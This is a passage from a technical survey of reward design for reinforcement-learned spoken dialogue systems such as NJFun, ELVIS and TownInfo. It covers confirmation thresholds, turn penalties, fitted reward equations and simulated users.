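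The learned policy began with "How may I help you?" and used narrower questions if it had to ask again. It confirmed details mainly when the recogniser had low confidence in them, but the threshold depended on the detail and on how the call had gone so far. It sometimes confirmed details even at high confidence. When one caller asked for winetasting in Lambertville in the morning, the recogniser had high confidence in all three details. NJFun accepted the activity but asked the caller to confirm the town and the time.

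The policy may have skipped some confirmations, even with no turn penalty, because a confirmation can itself go wrong. If the recogniser mistakes a caller's "yes" for "no", the system discards a correct answer and may not get it back. Singh and colleagues' model gives some support to this explanation. With open questions, always confirming was worth 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.06 for never confirming. With restrictive questions, always confirming was worth 0.01, compared with 0.09 for never confirming. Some of the skipped confirmations may also have been due to chance, since 311 calls provide few examples of the rarer states.

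The policy improved the results it was trained on, and some closely related measures, but callers' ratings hardly changed.

| Measure | Training calls | Test calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with all three details right | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Success with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Accuracy of the details (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Overall feedback (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
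| Would use the system regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Callers got what they wanted more often, but there is no sign that they liked the system better. A satisfaction survey alone might have missed the improvement in success. The reward was based only on success, so it did not train the system to make calls more pleasant.

The benefit also depended on callers' experience with the system. Success rose from 46% to 69% in people's third to sixth calls but fell from 66% to 55% in their first two, although that drop was not statistically significant. The average may therefore be a poor guide for a service that most people call only once.

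The model also overestimated the learned policy's value at 0.534, which corresponds to a success rate of about 77%, compared with the 64% that new callers achieved. A learner that picks the best of many policies from limited data often picks one whose value it has overestimated. The model predicted 66% success for a simple rule that always asked open questions and always confirmed. Singh and colleagues didn't test that rule on new callers, so it might have done as well as the learned policy.

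### A reward from a human-operated prototype

ELVIS and NJFun both needed a working system to collect calls. Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, wanted a reward for an in-car music player that didn't exist yet. They used a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person, the wizard, plays the part of the system. Six wizards helped 21 people find music while the users drove in a simulator, and the users rated each task afterwards. A regression on how easy users found the task gave

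Ease = −20.2 × turns + 11.8 × completion + 8.7 × presentation.

The presentation score measures how much users liked the way the system showed or read out its results. Unlike in ELVIS, the equation included dialogue length, with a large penalty of 20.2 points per turn. In the dialogues that Rieser and Lemon scored as examples, full completion earned 118 points. If completion is treated as all or nothing, an extra turn must raise the chance of success by more than 20.2/118, or about 17 percentage points, to increase the expected reward. That is more than three times the 5 percentage points needed with a bonus of 20 and a turn penalty of 1. The learned policy made heavy use of implicit confirmations, which don't need a turn of their own.

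The equation explained only about 12% of the variation in ratings, after adjustment for the number of terms, so the reward left out most of what made a task feel easy or hard.

To work out how many songs to present, Rieser and Lemon fitted curves relating the presentation score to the number of songs. The score for a list on the screen peaked at about 15 songs, and the score for reading songs aloud became negative at four. The screen curve penalized very long lists enormously. In one simulated dialogue, a list of 142 songs brought the total reward down to about −18,700, and the penalty for the list equalled that for more than 900 extra turns. It is hard to believe that any user would have accepted that many turns to avoid a long list. The error did little harm here because the designers wanted to avoid long lists anyway, but a similar curve could badly distort a policy if long lists were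 sometimes useful.

Rieser and Lemon trained the policy on about 20,000 simulated dialogues. They then compared it with a policy that imitated the wizards' average behaviour, in 204 dialogues with 17 users. The learned policy took an average of 5.1 turns versus 5.9 for the imitation, and showed about 9 songs on the screen versus 52. Users rated it 5.5 out of 7 for ease, and the imitation 4.8.

This shows that a policy trained on a reward fitted to a small experiment can outperform the people who took part in it. The researchers didn't train a policy on guessed weights for comparison, so the result doesn't show that fitted weights are better. The test also provides little evidence about confirmation, because users typed their requests and the system had no speech recognition errors to catch.

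### Fitting the weights again

Rieser and Lemon repeated the regression on the user test ratings, separately for each policy. Walker's two studies of ELVIS also produced two equations for nearly the same system. The ELVIS weights are on a different scale from the music player's, so they should be compared only with each other.

| Calls used for the fit | Weight on success | Weight on length | Other weights | Variation explained |
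|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS, 108 calls | 0.21 | −0.15 | Recognition 0.47 | 38% |
| ELVIS, 219 calls | 0.27 | None | Recognition 0.54, interruptions −0.09, rejections 0.15 | 39% |
| Music player, wizards | 0.12 | −0.20 | Presentation 0.09 | 12% |
| Music player, imitation policy | None | −0.34 | Presentation 0.54 | 55% |
| Music player, learned policy | None | −0.36 | Presentation 0.49 | 48% |

Rieser and Lemon concluded that their reward was relatively stable, since longer dialogues always lowered the ratings and better presentation always raised them. An equation fitted to one of the two policies also predicted ratings of the other about as well. But the relative weights, which determine how many turns a better result is worth, changed a great deal between the wizard experiment and the user test. Walker and colleagues had warned against assuming that a fitted equation would apply to other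 systems or tasks.

The later music-player equations no longer include task success because almost everyone completed the tasks. A regression can't estimate how much success matters to users when nearly every call succeeds, even if it matters a great deal. Updating the reward with data from a system that already works well is therefore risky. If the next version were trained on either of the later equations, finding the right song would earn nothing in itself, and every turn would still carry a penalty. The best policy might then be to show an attractive list and end the dialogue without checking that the list contained the right song. Nobody reported training such a system.

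A measure can also predict satisfaction without causing it. In the ELVIS training calls, satisfaction was lower in calls with more interruptions. In the test, interruptions rose from 3.7 to 7.8 per call, but callers were more satisfied. The learned policy started reading messages without being asked, so many callers may have interrupted to skip the ones they didn't need.

The positive weight on rejections is even stranger, because a system that could choose when to say it hadn't understood might earn more reward by saying so unnecessarily. A system could also raise its recognition score by asking easy, unnecessary questions, much as it could under Pietquin and Renals's cost function, which gives credit for confident recognition. ELVIS could do little of this, because its rejection rule was fixed and it could choose only among options its designers considered reasonable.

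These exploits are therefore possibilities inferred from the equations, and were not observed in any of the experiments. The closest test is Rieser and Lemon's second regression, which used ratings of a policy already trained to keep dialogues short and present results well. Both measures still predicted how easy users found the task. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one round of training, with 17 users and a policy with little freedom to exploit the reward.

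## A ticket-booking simulation and the price of confirming

Callers' ratings show which conversations people prefer, but not how uncertain a system should be about a fact before it uses a turn to check it. In *Using Factored Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialog Management*, Williams, Poupart and Young (2005) built a simulated ticket service small enough for a computer to work this out. They set the reward by hand. Williams and Young used the same simulation in a 2007 article.

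The flight-information system had to learn a good policy by trial and error. For the ticket service, a program called Perseus calculated one from a full description of the simulated caller and recogniser. Williams and colleagues ran Perseus with enough computation that adding more would not have raised the expected return. When the policy did something strange, the likely cause was therefore the reward or the simulation rather than incomplete learning.

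### Three cities and a belief

The caller wants a ticket from one of three cities to another, which gives six possible itineraries, and never changes their mind. The system can greet the caller with "How can I help you?", ask where they are leaving from or going to, ask them to confirm a city, print a ticket or abandon the call. Counting every city and itinerary separately, that makes 16 actions. The caller has 18 possible replies, such as naming a city, giving the whole itinerary, saying yes or no, or staying silent.

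A state consists of the caller's itinerary, their latest reply and a short record of the dialogue. The record shows whether this is the first turn and how often the caller has mentioned the origin and the destination (never, once or more than once for each). A slot mentioned more than once counts as confirmed. This gives 6 × 18 × 18 = 1,944 states, plus one for the end of the call.

The recogniser makes an error with a fixed probability, and each error replaces the caller's reply with one of the other 17, all equally likely. At an error rate of 30%, "yes" becomes "no" less than 2% of the time.

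The system cannot observe the state directly, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each itinerary. After each reply, it multiplies each itinerary's probability by the chance of hearing that reply if the itinerary were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose a simpler, invented recogniser gets a city right 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. The system asks for the departure city three times and hears A, then B, then A.

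| Latest answer heard | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C | Single best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | None |
| A | 70% | 15% | 15% | A |
| B | 45% | 45% | 10% | B |
| A | 79% | 17% | 4% | A |

After the second reply, a system that stores only the latest answer would act as though B were 70% likely to be right, when the true probability is 45%. Williams and colleagues built a simpler model of this kind for comparison, an ordinary Markov decision process with 11 states.

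### What each part of the reward prevented

| Event | Reward | Fault it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Printing the right ticket | +10 | Ending the call without doing the job |
| Printing the wrong ticket | −10 | Acting on a doubtful city |
| Abandoning the call | −5 | Hanging up when the call could still succeed |
| Confirming a slot the caller has not mentioned | −3 | Guessing instead of asking |
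| Greeting the caller after the first turn | −100 | Starting again in mid-call |
| Any other action | −1 | Unnecessary questions |

The discount factor was 0.95. In *Factored Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Dialogue Management*, Williams, Poupart and Young explained that odd behaviour, or giving up early on a hopeless call, is less serious than getting the caller's goal wrong, so abandoning a call earns −5 and printing a wrong ticket earns −10. If both had earned −10, printing a random ticket would always have been at least as good as giving up.

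The penalty of 100 works as a ban, because the right ticket earns only 20 points more than the wrong one. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a designer can list the actions the system may take in each state. Williams and colleagues considered such lists impractical for a system that is never certain which state it is in, so they used the reward to discourage inappropriate actions. The designers of a telephone dialler later forbade actions outright.

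They added the penalty of 3 after an early trial in which the reward covered only success and efficiency, and the system asked callers to confirm cities they had never mentioned. To the researchers' surprise, this policy was optimal, because the system recognised answers to confirmation questions more accurately than answers to other questions, and with so few cities it could find the right one by elimination.

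Guessing the departure city can take fewer turns than asking for it. Suppose there are three equally likely cities, and the system always recognizes "yes" and "no" but gets the answer to an open question right only 70% of the time. If it begins with "Are you leaving from A?", it needs one turn when the answer is yes and two when the answer is no, for an average of 1.67. If it first asks where the caller is leaving from and then checks the answer, it needs two turns when it recognized the city correctly and three when it didn't, for an average of 2.3. Guessing is still quicker with four cities, but asking first is quicker with five. The fault came partly from the small number of cities in the toy problem, and a designer who moved to a realistic number might never have seen it.

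If the system loses 3 points for the first guess instead of 1, guessing loses at least 3.67 points on average, while asking first still loses 2.3. The larger penalty therefore removes the incentive to guess, but as a side effect, the new policies sometimes asked for the same city several times instead of asking the caller to confirm it. A likely reason is that the system can't be sure what the caller has mentioned. In one sample conversation, the caller says "I'd like to go to B" and the recogniser returns "from B". Asking the caller to confirm the departure city would then incur the 3-point penalty, because the caller hasn't mentioned it. If there is a 20% chance that the caller hasn't mentioned a slot, asking for confirmation loses 1.4 points on average, while asking for the slot again always loses 1.

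### When a confirmation pays

Suppose that the system has a best guess at the itinerary and only one of the two cities is in doubt. Let b be the belief that the guess is right, B the success bonus, F the penalty for a wrong ticket and c the turn penalty. Let V be the expected return from the rest of the call if the caller answers "no". Leaving out the discount, printing the ticket now returns

bB − (1 − b)F.

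If the system can rely on the caller's answer, confirming first returns

−c + bB + (1 − b)V.

The term bB appears in both and cancels, so confirming is better if (1 − b)(V + F) > c, or

b < 1 − c/(V + F).

With V = 5 and F = 10, the system should confirm any guess less than 93% likely to be right if c = 1, or less than 80% if c = 3. The discount of 0.95 lowers these thresholds to 90% and 77%, because confirming also delays the bonus.

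The success bonus affects the threshold only through V, the return the system can still expect after a "no", because a correct guess earns the bonus whether or not the system checks it. Suppose the system needs three more turns after a "no" and succeeds 90% of the time. V is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 3 = 5, the value used above. Doubling the bonus raises V to 14 and the threshold to 96%. Doubling the wrong-ticket penalty F instead lowers V to 4, but the threshold is also 96% because V + F is 24 in both cases.

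Holding V at 5 understates the effect of raising the turn penalty, because the higher penalty also applies to the three turns after a "no". In the next table, V changes with c but never falls below −5, since the system can always abandon the call.

| Turn penalty | Confirm below this belief if V stays at 5 | V after three more turns | Confirm below this belief with that V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 7.7 | 99.4% |
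| 1 | 93.3% | 5 | 93.3% |
| 3 | 80% | −1 | 66.7% |
| 5 | 66.7% | −5 | Never |

Suppose the system is 70% sure of a city. With a turn penalty of 1, it should confirm. With a penalty of 3, it should still confirm under the fixed value of V, but under the more realistic value it should print the ticket at once, which would give 30% of these callers a ticket to or from the wrong city. The best policy under the stated reward is then to skip grounding. With a penalty of 5, the system should never confirm anything. A call that needs three questions would not be worth starting, because even certain success would return 10 − 15 = −5, the same as hanging up immediately.

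The formula assumes that the system understands every answer to a confirmation. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reports that AT&T's commercial telephone systems correctly recognised 92.1% of replies to yes/no questions, compared with 77.6% of replies that named a city and state. Most errors on yes/no questions came from callers who said something unexpected, such as "Wait which airport do you have me leaving from?" When callers kept to the expected words, accuracy was 99.8%. Even if the system mistook the other 8% of answers for their opposites, the undiscounted threshold at c = 1 would fall only from 93% to 90%, so the assumption makes little difference at this turn penalty.

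Unreliable answers give the system a reason to check the same fact again, which matters more when the turn penalty is very small. Suppose the system mistakes 8% of answers for their opposites, independently each time, and starts with a belief of 70%. One "yes" raises the belief to 96.4%, a second to 99.7% and a third to 99.97%. The right ticket is worth 20 points more than the wrong one, so the expected loss from booking the wrong ticket is 0.72 points after the first "yes", too little for another check to justify a turn penalty of 1. The expected loss falls to about 0.065 points after the second "yes" and less than 0.006 after the third. With a turn penalty of 0.01 and no discounting, the best policy therefore asks the caller to confirm the same city three times in a row.

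The simulation's discount of 0.95 would have ruled out the third check, because postponing a bonus of 10 by one turn lowers its value by about 0.5 points. The simulated caller would not have discouraged the check, since the caller's reply depended only on the itinerary and what the system had just said. Williams and colleagues presented detailed results only for a turn penalty of 1, so these cases follow from the formula, not from their experiments.

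### When to abandon the call

Printing a ticket returns 10b − 10(1 − b), or 20b − 10, and abandoning the call returns −5. If those are the only choices, the system should abandon the call when b is below 0.25. At the start of a call, every itinerary has a probability of one in six, so printing a random ticket would return −6.7 on average, which is worse than abandoning the call.

But the system can usually ask another question. Suppose the question has a probability q of settling the itinerary, and the system abandons the call if it doesn't. Asking then returns −1 + 10q − 5(1 − q), which is better than the −5 for abandoning the call immediately if q is above 1/15, or about 7%. A belief below 0.25 is therefore a poor reason to hang up if the system still has a useful question to ask.

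With n turns left and a chance p of success at the end, continuing has a higher expected reward than abandoning if p is above (n + 5)/20. With five turns left, the threshold is 50%. It would have been 25% if abandoning had carried the full penalty of 10, so the reduced penalty makes the system quicker to give up. Whether that is a fault depends on what happens to the caller next, since a transfer to a human operator may be worth far more than −5 and a disconnected call may be worth less.

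### How recognition errors changed the results

Williams and colleagues tested error rates from 0 to 65%. Two sample conversations show how the policy adapted. At an error rate of 10%, the system greets the caller, asks for the destination, then the departure city, and prints the ticket. At 30%, with the same replies from the caller, it adds "Where are you leaving from again?" before printing. The extra question lowers the undiscounted return from 7 to 6, but protects against an error that is now more common. Repeating the question is a form of grounding, although the system never asks for a yes or no.

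The expected return fell steadily as errors increased. The belief-based policy had a higher return than the simpler model at every error rate, and the gap widened as recognition got worse. The comparison somewhat favoured the belief-based policy, because Perseus received the exact probabilities of the caller's replies and the recogniser's errors, while the simpler model had to learn from practice dialogues. The researchers had also chosen the caller's probabilities themselves, guided by their experience of testing such systems with people. They tested policies calculated for error rates of 15, 35 and 55% at other error rates, and found that the policies lost some reward but none failed badly.

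Three hand-written controllers provided another comparison. All began with the greeting and then asked for whatever was missing.

- **Never confirm.** The controller repeated its question if the answer made no sense, and printed the ticket as soon as it had both cities.
- **Give up at the first problem.** It worked in the same way, but abandoned the call after a nonsensical or inconsistent answer.
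- **Always confirm.** It asked the caller to confirm each city before moving on.

The calculated policy did at least as well as all three controllers at every error rate. Without recognition errors, it earned exactly as much as the two controllers that didn't confirm, since there was nothing to check. Its lead over the controller that never confirmed was at most about 1.2 points, roughly the penalty for one question. The controller that always confirmed came last at every error rate, even when most replies were wrong.

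That is surprising because, by the formula, any city less than 93% certain should be confirmed. Williams and colleagues explained that the penalty for the extra turns outweighed the benefit of the added certainty. The controller also used the answers badly. If it heard a different city in reply to a confirmation question, it replaced the old city with the new one and asked about that instead. When a caller said "yes" to a correct departure city, eight of the 17 possible errors named a different departure city. At an error rate of 30%, about 14% of those answers would have replaced a correct city with a wrong one.

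So the poor result is evidence against one particular way of confirming, but only weak evidence against confirming often. Williams and colleagues improved all three controllers without giving them any new actions. The system kept a belief and, at every turn, moved to the step of the hand-written plan with the highest expected return, even if the plan had no link to that step. This raised the return in almost every case, often bringing it close to that of the calculated policy. A designer with a satisfactory flow chart could get much of the benefit by tracking beliefs more carefully, without having a computer design the dialogue.

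The recogniser in these tests did not indicate how reliable each answer was. Williams, Poupart and Young, in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management*, added a confidence score between 0 and 1. More informative scores led to higher returns, and the gain was largest when errors were most common. Including the scores when Perseus calculated the policy made little difference, as long as the system used them to update its belief during the call. The researchers suggested this might be because most dialogues lasted only a few turns.

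### What a check costs in practice

The simulation deducts 1 point for every ordinary question and 10 for a wrong ticket because Williams and colleagues thought those numbers were sensible. Other researchers tried to estimate the relative penalties from recorded dialogues, or to make simulated grounding more realistic. Pietquin (2007), in *Learning to ground in spoken dialogue systems*, built a simulated user that could take part in grounding, which let a learner choose a short checking exchange as an action, though the learner still needs a value for that exchange.

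Many systems make the decision with fixed confidence thresholds, rejecting any answer that scores too low. *Modeling the cost of misunderstanding errors in the CMU Communicator dialog system* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2001) estimated what a travel-planning system lost by accepting wrong answers and by rejecting right ones. Bohus and Rudnicky later estimated these losses for a system that booked conference rooms, and *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) used them to choose a separate threshold for each dialogue state.

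Williams and Young's 2007 article cites a finding by Bohus and Rudnicky that the best threshold was often zero, meaning that the system should not reject any answer for low confidence. The system may still need to check an answer before acting on it. It can use a doubtful "Boston" to choose which city to ask about, whereas throwing the answer away forces the caller to start again. A system with a belief can use even a very doubtful answer to adjust its probabilities a little.

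In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) estimated the cost of confirmation as well as rejection. Sixteen Swedish speakers used a system that guided them on foot through a virtual city. The system didn't know where they were, so they had to describe what they could see. If a user mentioned a red building, the system could accept this silently, repeat it in its next question (implicit confirmation), ask "A red building?" (explicit confirmation) or reject it and ask what the user had said.

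Skantze measured costs in syllables spoken by the user and the system, because this total best predicted users' satisfaction, accounting for 62% of its variation. A misunderstanding about the user's position could mean starting the positioning again, which took 97 syllables on average. Going to the wrong destination took about 262. The table applies Skantze's cost formulas to three things a user might say. The percentages are the probability that the system heard correctly.

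| What the system heard | Syllables lost if it accepts an error | Reject | Confirm explicitly | Confirm implicitly | Accept silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can see a mailbox" | 76 | Below 11% | 11–76% | 76–83% | Above 83% |
| "I can see a two storey building" | 11 | Below 71% | Never | Never | Above 71% |
| "I want to go to an ATM" | 262 | Below 47% | 47–96% | Never | Above 96% |

A mailbox rules out most of the places where the user could be, so the system gains a lot from a correct report of one and loses a lot from a wrong one. Many places have a two-storey building nearby, so that report is hardly worth confirming. The destination affects the rest of the journey, so the system should confirm it unless it is almost certain. One conversation therefore needs three thresholds for accepting an answer without confirming it, ranging from 71 to 96%. A single turn penalty and a single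 failure penalty can reproduce these thresholds only if the simulation represents the later consequences of each mistake. The ticket simulation didn't need to represent them, because a wrong departure city and a wrong destination were equally bad.

Some of these losses came from how the system asked. Users failed to confirm a correct detail in 33% of explicit confirmations, and failed to correct a wrong one in 82% of implicit confirmations. Skantze thought that they often didn't recognise a short phrase such as "Red?" as a question, partly because the system's intonation was poor. When a user correctly reported a mailbox, explicitly confirming it took only 3.4 syllables, but the risk that the user wouldn't confirm it added another 18 on average. At the measured failure rates, asking was better than silent acceptance only when the system was less than 77% sure. If users had always confirmed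 correct details, asking would have been better up to 95%.

Changing the turn penalty would not have made those questions easier to understand. A designer whose system skipped too many confirmations might do more by rewording them, which would make each one more useful and raise the threshold without changing the reward. Skantze acknowledged that the costs would then need to be measured again, because the estimates came from dialogues with hand-set thresholds and would change once the system behaved differently. Skantze had not yet tested a system that used the new thresholds.

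## A town-information system trained in simulation and tried on real users

TownInfo was a research system that let people search by voice for hotels, bars and restaurants and marked the results on a map. In *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users* (2006), Lemon, Georgila and Henderson compared a policy they had written by hand with one learned from recorded calls in which people booked flights. In 2008, Frampton and Lemon used the same system to test policies learned entirely from simulated callers.

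### Learning from recorded flight bookings

The recordings came from COMMUNICATOR, a US research programme in which several groups built spoken systems for booking travel. Henderson, Lemon and Georgila used 697 of these calls in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data* (2005) and 1,683 in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets* (2008). The 2008 paper's training reward subtracted 1 point for each system action. At the end of the call, it added 100 points if the system had completed the task, another 100 if the caller thought it had, and up to 132 for the caller's answers to four survey questions. The weights on those answers came from a regression on callers' ratings, as in the work on ELVIS.

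Excluding the survey, an extra action was worth taking if it raised the chance of both kinds of completion by more than half a percentage point. The system earned no points for confirming anything.

The learner had only the recordings, so it could not try an action and see the result. When it chose the action with the highest estimated reward, it tended to pick closing actions even at the start of a call, and it kept asking for details the caller had already given. Henderson and colleagues suggested that the recorded systems had taken those closing actions mainly in calls that were going well, so the learner associated them with high rewards. A larger success bonus would have strengthened that association.

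To keep the policy close to what the recordings covered, they chose the action with the highest value of

S(s, a) × [Q(s, a) − u].

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated reward for action a in state s, and S(s, a) is the estimated probability that one of the recorded systems would have taken that action in that state. The last term, u, is the assumed reward for situations outside the recordings. Suppose at the start of a call, ending the call has an estimated reward of 200 but a probability of only 0.1%, while asking for the departure city has an estimated reward of 150 and a probability of 60%. With u at 0, the products of reward and probability are 0.2 and 90, so the system asks for the city. If u is very low, the policy copies the most common action.

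In the 2005 experiments, pure copying worked best. Giving reinforcement learning more influence raised the average number of confirmed slots from 1.9 to 2.1 out of four, but lowered the number of filled slots from 3.6 to 2.8. Henderson and colleagues thought the system might be ending calls before it had filled every slot. The training reward discouraged this, since a missing detail could put 200 points at risk and asking for it deducted only a point or two, so the likely cause was too little data rather than the reward weights.

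With more recordings and better annotation, mixing copying with reinforcement learning did slightly better than copying alone. In the 2008 tests on simulated callers, the best mixed policy scored 140.3, compared with 138.3 for pure copying and 34.9 for pure reinforcement learning. The gain over copying came mainly from shorter calls.

### Points for confirming what is already certain

Simulated callers don't fill in surveys, so Henderson and colleagues based those scores on the four slots needed for a flight (the two cities, the date and the time) instead of the training reward. They gave 25 points for each slot the system had filled by the end of the call and another 25 if the caller had also confirmed it, then subtracted 1 point for each system action. The table applies this scoring to an invented call in which the recogniser makes no mistakes.

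| System action | Slots filled | Slots confirmed | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for both cities | 2 | 0 | 49 |
| Ask for the date and time | 4 | 0 | 98 |
| Confirm both cities | 4 | 2 | 147 |
| Confirm the date and time | 4 | 4 | 196 |
| Offer a flight | 4 | 4 | 195 |

Without the two confirmations, the caller would have got the same flight sooner, but the score would have been 97.

Confirming a slot gains 25 points and loses 1, so it adds 24 points even if the system is already certain. In the ticket-booking simulation, by contrast, a check was worth less the surer the system became. Under this score, the system could take 24 actions to confirm one certain slot and still gain a point. Confirming the same slot again gains nothing and loses a point, so the score encourages a system to check everything once. This wastes at most four short turns if all the details were right and the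 caller answers clearly.

Henderson and colleagues chose these numbers because confirmed slots are more likely to be correct. They noted that if the score is proportional to the chance that a slot is right, the numbers imply that a confirmed slot is twice as likely to be right as an unconfirmed one. That is reasonable if the recogniser gets about half the details wrong. If the score had instead followed the actual probability, with 50 points for a slot that is certainly right, a check could have raised the total score only when that probability was below 98%.

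The confirmation points also strongly affected how the recorded COMMUNICATOR systems ranked. IBM's system filled about as many slots as the average system and used the fewest actions, but it got only 0.6 slots confirmed per call, against an average of 2.5. It ranked last of the eight systems with the confirmation points and first without them. It would have beaten the average if each confirmation had been worth less than about 11 points. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that the score penalised systems whose recognisers were good enough to make confirmation unnecessary. They said the score was not suitable for comparing individual COMMUNICATOR systems, and they reported a second one that ignored confirmations.

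They did not observe over-confirmation in their own policy. The best mixed policy confirmed an average of 2.8 out of four slots, and its training did not use the confirmation points. The over-confirmation is inferred only from how the score is calculated, and would be a risk for a designer who used this score as a training reward.

Frampton and Lemon (2006), in *Learning More Effective Dialogue Strategies Using Limited Dialogue Move Features*, did train a flight-booking system on a reward that required confirmation. The system earned 100 points for searching the database with all four slots confirmed, and lost 75 for searching with any slot unconfirmed. It also lost 50 for passing the call to a human operator, 100 if the simulated caller hung up, and 5 for every turn. Confirming the remaining slots therefore scored better than passing on the call if it took fewer than 30 extra turns. As this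 reward would suggest, the learned policies searched only when all four slots were confirmed, and with enough training they never passed a call to an operator.

Some of those confirmations may have been unnecessary, but the experiment couldn't show which ones. The system's state recorded only whether a slot was empty, filled or confirmed, so it didn't distinguish a city the system was sure of from a doubtful one. The policies saved turns by using implicit confirmations wherever possible.

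### A trial with 18 users

To move the flight policy to TownInfo, Lemon and colleagues mapped its slots to TownInfo's. For a restaurant search, the destination city became the type of food, the departure date became the price and the departure time became the location. When the policy chose to ask for the destination, TownInfo asked what food the user wanted. The policy also had a fourth slot, the departure city, which the system always marked as filled.

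Eighteen people each carried out ten tasks, such as finding a hotel room in the middle of town at any price. Each person did five tasks with the learned policy and five with the hand-written one, and half the people started with the learned policy. After each task, they wrote down what the system had found and whether it matched their search, then rated the conversation. The two versions of the system differed only in their policy. The hand-written policy used implicit confirmations when confidence was above a fixed threshold and explicit ones when it was below.

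| Average per dialogue | Hand-written policy | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that users considered complete | 67.6% | 81.8% | < 0.03 |
| System turns | 14.9 | 11.6 | < 0.01 |
| Combined reward | 60.5 | 74.9 | < 0.03 |
| User rating (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 2.67 | Not significant |

The combined reward gave 100 points for a task that the user considered complete and subtracted 1 for each system turn. With the learned policy, it rose by 14.4 points, or 23.8%, from 60.5 to 74.9. Applying the formula to the averages in the table gives 52.7 and 70.2 instead, a difference that Lemon and colleagues don't explain. The ranking is the same either way, because the learned policy was both more successful and quicker. It would have scored higher with any success bonus and any turn penalty, so the trial provides little evidence about which weights are best. As with NJFun, users didn't rate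 the learned policy any higher.

Lemon and colleagues found that the learned policy confirmed less often than the hand-written one, even though the 25-point bonus for confirmation would have encouraged the opposite. The policy hadn't learned to skip checks when recognition confidence was high, because the flight recordings contained no confidence scores.

The learned policy could also leave a slot empty and move on, whereas the hand-written one always came back to it, which caused trouble when the recogniser had difficulty with a particular user's answer. Skipping a slot did little harm because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants. At worst, the system presented all six options of the requested type for the user to choose from. Skipping slots helped TownInfo users, but in a city with 600 restaurants the same policy could make an offer too early and present hundreds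 of results.

The researchers acknowledged that a better hand-written policy could include the same behaviour. It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the 2005 work they cited got its best results by copying the recorded systems. In their survey, Frampton and Lemon described even the later mixed policy as almost entirely a product of copying.

Henderson and colleagues took the trial as evidence that a policy that does well in simulation also does well with people. But nobody had run the hand-written TownInfo policy on the simulated callers, so the trial could not show whether the simulator would have ranked the two policies correctly.

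### Simulated callers who always answer

A simulator can rank policies badly. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) describes three simulators built from the same 697 COMMUNICATOR calls. The simplest, a bigram model, chose each reply based only on the system's last action. The second, based on the simulated user in the AT&T flight experiment, allowed only sensible kinds of reply. The third, based on Pietquin's work, also gave the simulated caller a goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction.

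A separate policy was trained on each simulator for 100,000 calls, earning 20 points for filling and confirming all four slots and losing 1 for every action. The policies were then tested with the score that gave 25 points for each filled slot and 25 more for each confirmed one. On its own simulator, the bigram policy scored 129.9, 20% better than the best hand-written COMMUNICATOR system at 108.2. On the Pietquin simulator, it scored only 62.9. The policies trained on the two better simulators did about as well as the bigram policy on the bigram simulator.

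The bigram policy failed because, in many states, it confirmed a detail implicitly without asking anything, as if a travel agent said "You're flying to Boston" and then waited. In the recordings, callers had often replied to turns that contained an implicit confirmation, so the bigram simulator replied too. The Pietquin simulator often stayed silent, especially if the detail was correct, and the system spent turn after turn waiting for a confirmation that didn't come. The policy worked well with the bigram simulator, and neither more training nor a small change to the turn penalty would have taught the learner that real callers might say nothing.

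Testing on a second simulator revealed that fault but not another, which was that the policies asked for too much at once. All three began by asking for all four slots together, and on average they requested more than 90% of the unknown slots in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. The reward encouraged this because an action lost one point whether it asked for one detail or four. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real callers to give answers that were harder to recognise, or to hang up, but none of the simulators represented the difficulty of answering so many questions.

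They also checked the policies against the recorded calls. If a policy was good, calls should have scored higher the more closely the original system's actions happened to match it. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the second policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy. This ranked the bigram policy last without using simulated callers, but it provided little evidence about opening with four questions, because the recorded systems hadn't done that.

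The simulated callers in Frampton and Lemon's 2006 experiments might fail to answer a question, but they always gave a usable answer eventually. No caller had, for example, a home town whose name the recogniser always got wrong. Every learned policy therefore filled and confirmed all four slots in every test call, and the best scored 191 out of a possible 197. The recorded COMMUNICATOR systems averaged 115 with real callers.

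This made repeating a question look almost harmless. One policy tracked only which slots were empty, filled or confirmed, so if an answer failed, its state didn't change and it asked the same question again. Another also tracked what the system and the caller had just done, so it could offer help or move to a different slot. In simulation, the repeating policy needed 9.7 turns on average and the more flexible one 8.8, and both always succeeded.

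The difference mattered more when Frampton and Lemon retrained the policies for TownInfo's three slots and tested them on real users. According to Frampton and Lemon's survey, the flexible policy completed 19% more tasks on average than the repeating policy and a hand-written one. Users who heard a question or confirmation repeated became irritated and exaggerated their speech, which led to more recognition errors.

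An unnecessary confirmation can also make a caller hang up. Suppose a completed task earns 100 points, each turn loses 1, and an unnecessary confirmation makes 3% of callers hang up on a task that would otherwise have succeeded. The confirmation then lowers the average score by about 4 points, but by only 1 in a simulator whose callers never hang up.

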